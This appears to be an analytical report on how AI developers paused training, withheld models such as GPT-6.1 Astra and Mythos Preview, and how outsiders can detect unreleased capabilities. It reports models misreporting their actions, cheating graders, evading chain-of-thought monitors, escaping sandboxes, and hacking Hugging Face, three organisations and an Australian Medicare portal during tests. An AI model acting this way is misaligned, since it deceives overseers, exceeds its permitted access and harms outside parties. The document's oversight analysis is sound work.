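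Anthropic says the final version is, by almost every measure, the best-aligned model it had released, and that it did such things less often than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. It also says the new model's failures are more serious when they happen, because the model can do more. The incidents involved early versions that were still inside the company, so keeping the model from the public could not have prevented them. Limiting access to partners also failed to keep everyone else out, if reports are right that an unauthorised group got in through a contractor on the first day.

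OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that future generations of GPT-6 will use the same base model, and that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the bad behaviour and then use RL to reward the right behaviour. The base model comes from pretraining, so the company lost a launch and some later training but kept its main investment. News reports variously called the model cancelled, scrapped, shelved or paused. A list of the surviving checkpoints would be more informative to an investigator than any of these words.

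More reinforcement learning is a reasonable way to correct behaviour, but it may not work as intended. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, Mills (2026) explains that models trained this way also get better at gaming their rewards. Rewarding a model for honest reports could make it more honest, or better at producing reports that the grader accepts. To tell which has happened, OpenAI would need tests that were not used in training.

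Whether staff went on using GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes a statement to CNBC in which Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, and added, "But when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". She seems to mean that the bar for internal use is lower. But OpenAI had just halted tool-using work on its most capable models after an incident with a different model, and that pause may have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

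Customers did not have to wait long for a new model. The day after the cancellation, Wheatley (2026) reported on another model from the same generation in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*.

### How far internal models are ahead

Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. This claim is hard to check without results for both kinds of model on the same tests. Anthropic published such results in April, when Mythos Preview was internal and Opus 4.6 was on sale, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, Mythos Preview scored 94.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 91.3%. On the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, they scored 97.6% and 42.3% respectively. In a trial of attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced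 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two.

The science scores alone would have made the models seem nearly equal, partly because Opus 4.6 had left little room for improvement. These figures all come from Anthropic's own testing and cover one company at one moment. Neither company has published a similar comparison for the models that Mills's sources had in mind.

Newer evidence comes from mathematics, and outsiders can check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The proof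 is far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, not some easier claim. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately verified all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

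The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. This is weak evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award.

Outsiders have confirmed the result, but not which model helped produce it. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude. The claim that it was an unreleased "research" version comes from Mills. Lean can't identify the model, because it checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it.

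The division of labour is also uncertain. Alpöge said that he steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages. To measure how far Anthropic's model is ahead of the best public model, someone would have to give the public model the same computing power, several months, and the help of an equally good mathematician. Without that comparison, the proof is strong evidence of what Anthropic's model can do with an expert's help, but weaker evidence of the size of its lead.

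Mills also credits an unreleased OpenAI model with helping to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. She cites no outside check of these results, and each needs one, because the confirmation of Alpöge's proof applies only to that proof.

An earlier example suggests that a hidden lead can be brief. In August, MacRumors reported that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science for about $2,000. OpenAI released Astra less than a month later. An investigator using a mathematical result as evidence of a hidden lead therefore has to date both the result and the release.

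Mathematical skill is also not a dangerous capability in itself. A model that can keep a very long argument consistent may be good at planning a long cyberattack, but a proof doesn't test that. Such a proof does give a regulator good reason to ask how the same model scored on the developer's tests for hacking and biology.

### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

Mills attributes her account, published on 24 November, to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies and in the wider research community were debating whether to reserve frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought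 the problems could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Under one proposal, AI companies would keep their best models in-house and sell limited products built on them, for instance for science or mathematics. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers consider internal testing and use risky too.

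This is good evidence that the debate is taking place. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented it, and neither company denied it in the replies that Mills prints. Public statements are also consistent with it. In a September post on X, Anthropic's alignment lead quoted Amodei's warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Staff at frontier companies voiced a related concern in the July statement on pacing.

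The account is much weaker evidence of how common these views are. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety researchers or a small fraction of the staff, and worried people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources were outside the two companies. It is also unclear how many sources support each claim. Perhaps all of them knew about the debate, but only a few had seen the tests behind the most serious technical claim, that advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills gives no model name, date or test result for that claim. Business Today's article isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on the same report.

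The headline also overstates the article. It refers to models "too powerful to ever release", but the article describes a disagreement in which some people expect a solution.

The companies' on-the-record statements may be more useful to an investigator. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, but this doesn't address internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson did address it, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold back even when that goes against its own interests. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. This last claim is about building a model rather than selling it, and a regulator with access to the training logs could check it.

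### Whether the announcements are marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful that product is. Some AI researchers dismissed OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the feared harms never came. Jack Clark, who handled the public side of that decision, later co-founded Anthropic, so a sceptic could see the withholding of Mythos Preview as the same kind of publicity for a better model.

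The evidence of danger is much better for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the developers have since repaired it. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several others cost about $20,000 in computing power. A flaw it found in another system, FreeBSD, is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

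Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obvious rubbish until recently, then suddenly improved. He was describing AI tools in general, so his remark supports Anthropic's account of the trend more than its claims about this model.

Outsiders had to take the total number of flaws the model had found largely on trust, because developers had yet to repair 99% of them when Anthropic announced the model, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The Firefox trial was also less alarming than it sounds, because it covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and most of the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since repaired.

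The marketing explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly. The day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI told the public that its next product had misreported its own actions. The company may have gained some reputation for caution, but it is hard to see how this admission would help sell the models that share the same base.

Commercial timing mattered for the Riemann proof. Alpöge found it late on 15 November, when Anthropic was about to list its shares, and asked Amodei whether he could announce it. Any wish to impress investors would not affect whether the proof is correct, which people with no stake in Anthropic could check. The charge of marketing is stronger against claims made without evidence that others can check, such as "far more powerful", although that phrase came from unnamed sources and not from a press release.

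### Restraint, or a capability kept for private use

By withholding these models, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for months, and OpenAI gave up a major launch. Project Glasswing used the delay to repair software that billions of people depend on. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would probably have released Mythos Preview with some extra filters.

But the developers kept the capability in all three cases. OpenAI followed GPT-2 with the larger GPT-3. Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic planned to release more models like it. OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for its successors. The closest any developer came to abandoning a capability was when OpenAI reportedly deactivated the unnamed model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so only after the harm. The sceptical reading is therefore right that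 developers build dangerous models and keep them, and the decisions to withhold are evidence only of restraint in selling.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, one of its main competitors, and to Microsoft and Amazon. It would hardly have done so if it had wanted to keep the model's abilities to itself, so the sceptical reading goes too far if it implies that the companies held models back to gain a private advantage. But partners got the model for defensive security work, while Anthropic could use it for anything, including its own research. How much Anthropic gained from that research is not public.

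An investigator could settle much of this with internal records from the days around each announcement. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the investigator would check how many staff accounts could run the model on 27 September and on 29 September, what staff used it for, and who approved that use. If the number of accounts did not fall, OpenAI withheld the model only from its customers.

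## Checking the record of pauses in training

A company can cancel a model's launch and still go on training it. Most of the evidence on whether developers also stop building comes from posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic said they had interrupted their own work. Some of these interruptions halted training, while others only withdrew a finished model from staff or delayed certain jobs until safer computers were available.

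In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to its long-running model, the one that published benchmark results against instructions. The suspension stopped people from using the model, but IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also changed its training after finding that it remembered instructions less reliably during long sessions. Before restoring limited access for staff, OpenAI made the model easier to control, but there is no sign that it tried to make it less capable. An investigator would need the access logs to find out how many days staff went without the model.

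### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of them, about the size of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, later drove the attack on Hugging Face. At the time, the company was testing the model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Many copies of the model, or agents, worked on separate tasks and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. They got around both restrictions, and some looked for answers in other companies' systems.

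From 11 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, though OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

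OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop. According to its timeline, the first forbidden internet access was on 26 May, 54 days before that alert, and an internal team noticed such access in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff opened an incident, repaired the service and let the hacking tests resume, all within about four days. No one had dealt with the behaviour that caused the outage, because the leaders handling the outage did not know what the internal team's observations meant. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

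After 20 July, OpenAI did much more. It quarantined the research model's weights, and OpenAI (2026) added on 28 July that it had also encrypted the deactivated model and closed it to researchers. These steps ended internal use, at least for now. But anyone with the key could restore the model, so an investigator should ask who has the key and what approval they would need to use it.

OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It says it restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly", and staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. A long halt may not have been necessary to prevent the attack. When OpenAI replayed the events, it found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In July it was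 monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests.

### What it means to train on hacking tasks

The tests during the attack came from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Developers use similar collections to train models. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment consists of tasks, a computer for the model to work on, and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. In a typical cyber environment, the computer runs software with a flaw and contains a hidden string of text called a flag. The model has to exploit the flaw to read the flag, and the grader checks whether it succeeded.

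Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and four reach the flag. Training adjusts the weights so that the steps in those four attempts become more likely, and perhaps ten attempts succeed in the next round. If the developer runs the same tasks only as a test, the weights don't change, so the model learns nothing lasting.

Training a model in a cyber environment is therefore deliberate training in a dangerous capability if the grader rewards working attacks, whatever the developer's motive. An environment that rewards repairing software is harder to classify, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and finding flaws is also the first step in an attack. To classify it, an investigator would have to read the grader's code and check whether the developer used the scores to update the model.

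A model can also learn to cheat from its training environment. A grader that checks only for the flag gives full marks to a model that copied it from somewhere else. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or probing the limits of the model's tools, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the attack. The agents had plenty of reason to cheat on ExploitGym, because it included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

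OpenAI gives several reasons for measuring and improving its models' hacking skills. It says the tests show what safeguards a model needs before release. It also wants defenders to find flaws before attackers do, and it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A commercial reason is also easy to infer, because hacking skill is part of the product for some users. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

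Defense is a good reason to build such models somewhere secure, but it doesn't justify testing one on a network with a route to the internet. OpenAI has not claimed that it does.

### Astra in August and September

When OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused only the internal work that lacked the new security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

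On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption. It had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Many Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new standard and continued. Smaller-scale training to check how models behaved also continued.

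The dates make it doubtful that the two-week pause was a response to the Astra result, although Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If it was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The company later dated the pause to the period after the Hugging Face incident, though it also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Astra result and the Hugging Face incident probably both contributed to the wider slowdown. To separate their effects, an investigator would need the order that stopped the runs and the test results available on the day it was signed.

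OpenAI restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later, it formally designated Astra as Critical, meaning the model had crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking. At that point OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra on 3 September.

In August OpenAI called the largest run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run after pausing it. The difference matters for judging how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. Postponing a run delays future progress, while interrupting one can leave expensive computers idle unless the company uses them for something else.

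OpenAI's stated conditions for restarting were stronger security, wider monitoring and better evidence of alignment, meaning that a model does what its developers intend. Its new evidence of alignment included a simulation in which models were given the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around the July incident, and a different temptation might produce a different result.

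Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company reported at launch that Astra had more control over what it wrote there and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI had seen this mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even so, monitoring was one of the main safeguards behind the restart, and it had become less reliable with Astra, the model that made it necessary.

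### The eleven-day pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model used a configuration error to contact another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools inside the company. During this pause, it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

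The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI published that statement 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, anyone relying on the September announcement would have thought the pause was still in effect.

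During the interruption, OpenAI used its strongest models to test its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, including ways to reach the internet, and weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. The company said it had repaired the flaws, and that none of the routes to the internet was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing. If these attacks took place before 1 October, as the reported sequence implies, OpenAI was making heavy use of its models' hacking skill while ordinary work with them was suspended.

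The security work also benefited people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by a lot of web software. Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI told them. This is an example of the defensive value OpenAI claims for these models, and it came from the company's work to contain them.

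OpenAI resumed training under a new rule that its frontier models train without access to the live internet. They use stored copies of web pages for tasks that involve browsing. This restriction has outlasted the 11-day pause and may matter more. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would be.

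OpenAI itself judged that it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a research group that studies how to control AI systems, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

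### What Anthropic stopped

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The likely background is its disclosure on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations. An investigator should check whether the RL pause had already begun when Anthropic made its claim to Axios.

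"Higher-risk" could refer to what an environment teaches or to what it lets a model access. Pausing an environment that rewards working attacks interrupts deliberate training in hacking. But an environment for ordinary office tasks might also be high-risk if its internet connection is poorly secured, and pausing it would be little evidence that Anthropic is willing to stop training models to hack. A list of the paused environments, with their graders and network permissions, would show which kind were paused.

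On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced Anthropic's longest announced delay to date, saying the company had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He said that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

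Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives some evidence of what Anthropic did with the time. It reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. A company would be unlikely to move senior people away from building models only for show, but the staff figures also come from Anthropic.

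Anthropic continued other work, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out. The post also notes that no outsider saw the original pretraining date or will see when pretraining starts. However, Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its S-1 on 26 October, 35 days before the essay. That makes it less likely that the company invented the delay because, as the blogger concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

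A real delay may still slow a developer less than it seems to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) started a discussion of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the time on their later training. Nobody in the thread could rule this out. If so, Anthropic's computers may have stayed busy and its models may have kept improving, even though the next round of pretraining started late. Compute logs could show whether later training expanded to fill the gap.

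The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration of Anthropic's work. METR, which spent part of the autumn inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that rate holds for a year and the delay stops all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. METR's estimates range from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and even the lowest would give the equivalent of about 60 weeks.

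### How far the interruptions went

The announced dates allow a rough count for the main interruptions. "Trigger" here means an event that came before the stop, and there was more than one in August.

| Work stopped | Trigger | Resumption | Days stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Service outage, 4 July | By 8 July | About 4 at most | Repair of the service |
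| OpenAI's RL on models meant for deployment | Hugging Face attack, traced on 20 July; early evidence about Astra | Apparently by 18 August | 14 | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | The same | 28 August | 10 to 39 | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's training and tool-using work on its most capable models | Internet access during training, 20 September | 1 October | 11 | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
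| Anthropic's next pretraining run | None, according to Anthropic | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 42 | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |

The hold on OpenAI's largest run is given as a range because its start date is unknown. The run was on hold by 18 August, so the hold lasted at least 10 days. If it began as soon as OpenAI traced the attack, it lasted 39 days. The restart came 21 days after the "cannot rule out" conclusion about Astra, and the release came 27 days after that conclusion.

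These developers will interrupt training for days or weeks when they lose confidence that they can contain a model, then improve the containment and continue. None of the conditions in the table required a model to become less capable, and none let an outsider make the final decision. Even after the Astra result, the clearest case of a dangerous capability prompting a stop, OpenAI tightened the conditions of training but did not give up the capability it had found. Axios likewise wrote that "neither is stopping" in an August article about both companies.

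Even so, the pauses were more than symbolic. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and it moved staff from other work. It shut down the research model behind the attack and kept its later training offline. A developer determined to build as fast as possible would have skipped most of these measures. The companies might also reply that a pause should end once its cause has gone, and that six weeks is a long time when competitors are only a few months apart.

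Whether this is enough depends on how long the remaining problems will take to solve. Amodei argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If he is right, the interruptions so far gave developers time to repair particular systems but very little time to work on the underlying problem. The interruptions also can't show how Anthropic would act on its promise, because nobody has said what evidence would convince the company that AI can't be built safely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that in February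 Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause over dangerous capabilities.

### Other developers and pauses outside the count

Google and Meta had similar incidents during cyber testing. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during tests by an outside firm. The article's list of incidents does not show whether either developer interrupted training afterwards, and it has no entry for xAI or any Chinese developer, so it is too limited to compare their restraint with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A regulator would have to ask each of them for the dates on which it stopped training or tool use for safety reasons, and for explicit confirmation if there were none.

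Even for OpenAI and Anthropic, the count includes only the pauses they chose to make public, so it could easily be too low. Since August, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research staff to halt an activity if they receive a top-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Each halt would be a small pause, and the company could have had none or dozens. The public count could also make developers look more cautious than they are, because a company has more reason to announce that it stopped a run than that it continued one despite worrying results.

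## Detecting unreleased capabilities from outside

Developers choose which pauses and cancellations to announce, so anyone checking on them needs evidence that the developers did not select. Kwon and Casper list several sources of such evidence for a product on the market, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, and note that a model in internal use generates none of these. Outsiders have to rely on less direct signs: the chips and electricity a developer uses, the research it publishes, leaked files, insiders who talk to reporters, accidents, and any answers governments can get from companies.

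### Chips and electricity

Frontier training needs so many chips that the data centers housing them are hard to hide. Satellite photographs, planning applications and grid connections help outsiders estimate a site's capacity. Financial filings can reveal rented capacity, as when Anthropic's S-1 disclosed the company's contract with SpaceXAI.

A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the level above which California law treats a model as a frontier model, in about 29 days. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second. The estimate assumes the run gets 40% of that speed (40% utilisation), because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other.

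- Speed: 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- Time: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each. Electricity use on that scale shows that a site is busy, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It is also a poor measure of utilisation, and at 30% utilisation the same run would take 39 days.

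A run like this can finish before the next quarterly summary is due. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws both provide for quarterly summaries of internal use. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so the developer could complete three such runs in a row between summaries. By the time a regulator read about the first, staff might have been using the resulting model for two months.

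Computing totals also don't show what the training produced. The same 10^26 operations could go into a model good at chemistry or one good at breaking into computers. Fine-tuning an existing model for hacking, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Cyber, might add little to a total that includes pretraining.

Totals also don't reflect improvements in efficiency. If the computing needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, the pace that Stix and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 29 days to train now would take just under 10 days next year on the same chips. Its training would also fall well below 10^26 operations, so a regulator using that threshold would not detect it. Outside observers could therefore see no change at a developer whose methods were improving unusually fast.

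Capacity is more useful for setting an upper limit. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would complete about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If someone claims that the developer used 10^28 operations on a model in that year, either the claim is wrong or the developer used chips that nobody has counted.

### Published results and leaked files

A published result that outsiders can check proves that somebody had the capability by the publication date. The model behind it must have existed earlier, perhaps by months. But as with the Riemann proof, outsiders may not be able to tell from the result which model was used, or how much it contributed compared with the expert who guided it.

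Published research is also a biased sample of what unreleased models can do. A company gains prestige from publishing a new theorem but has good reasons not to publish a working cyberattack or a method for making a pathogen. So an outsider may see impressive mathematics from an unreleased model and learn nothing about whether it has dangerous capabilities.

Executives sometimes reveal more about internal use than research papers do. Kwon and Casper quote Amodei's remark that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and cite the goal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Regulators can use such remarks to decide what to ask about, but the remarks are poor measurements because executives who need investors have a reason to exaggerate.

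Leaked files can reveal a model before its developer announces it. Claude Mythos became known this way in late March 2026, when outsiders found a draft announcement among files that Anthropic had left exposed online. The leak came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but after its staff had started using the model.

A draft announcement is good evidence that a model exists, if the file is genuine. It is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because companies write announcements to impress and may revise them before publication. It also won't list the accounts with access or the tests that went badly. An investigator who finds one can use the model's name and the draft's date to request the underlying test results.

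### What insiders tell reporters

Insiders can describe things that leave no trace outside the company. How much weight their accounts deserve depends more on detail than on the number of sources. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites unnamed people who said Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test and broken into another company. They named the model and the outside testing firm, and one described the error that gave it internet access. Meta then confirmed the incident (Fortune, 2026).

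The anonymous warnings that Mills reported are harder to use because they lack such details. A company cannot confirm or refute them with a single document, but they may still help an investigator decide where to look.

Insiders also see only part of a large company. A researcher who works on biology tests may not know who can use the hacking model. People who fear losing their jobs or shares may stay quiet, and legal protection for whistleblowers varies between states. A company without leaks may therefore have little to hide, or its staff may be loyal, frightened or poorly informed.

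### Accidents

Accidents have exposed unreleased models that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one of the three models involved was an internal research model with no planned general release. Anthropic later assessed its capabilities as roughly equal to those of Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time. OpenAI also disclosed an experimental, internal-only model when it explained a breach in Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

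In Anthropic's three incidents, the company was testing Claude's hacking ability and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, and it broke into three real organisations. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse also broke into companies during tests that involved Irregular. In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI had given a model a research question about spending on medicines, and the model gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

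An accident like this does not necessarily indicate a dangerous capability. Claude used basic techniques, and Sabin (2026) says Gemini did too in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Their success shows that the tests were badly isolated and that some companies had weak security. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown flaw, which suggests unusual skill.

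The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are also weaker evidence that models were escaping than independent incidents would be. Irregular told Sabin that the Gemini case involved the same security issues as the incidents at other developers, so treating them as separate confirmations would count one contractor's problem several times.

Early accounts can be wrong too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After further experiments, the company said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and took reckless risks to finish their tasks.

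OpenAI's account of the Medicare incident also changed. In its first email to the agency, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed login credentials, but according to IT-Online's summary of OpenAI's later statement, the model retrieved credentials, among other things. Investigators should keep a dated copy of each version.

The victims are not a dependable source either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself had missed them until it searched its records, according to O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

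### How long the public waited

The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the prime minister's announcement. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* gives the month Google says it detected the incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) gives the date of Meta's confirmation. The waits in the last column are calculated from these dates, with a range where only the month of the event is public.

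| Incident | Event in 2026 | When the developer knew | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it | Wait from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 days |
| Anthropic, three breaches | April for the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, a fourth breach | January | August | September | Anthropic | At least seven months |
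| Google, Gemini test | May | July | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google | 110 to 140 days |
| Meta, Muse test | Not public | Probably by late July | 5 August | *The Information*, then Meta | Unknown |

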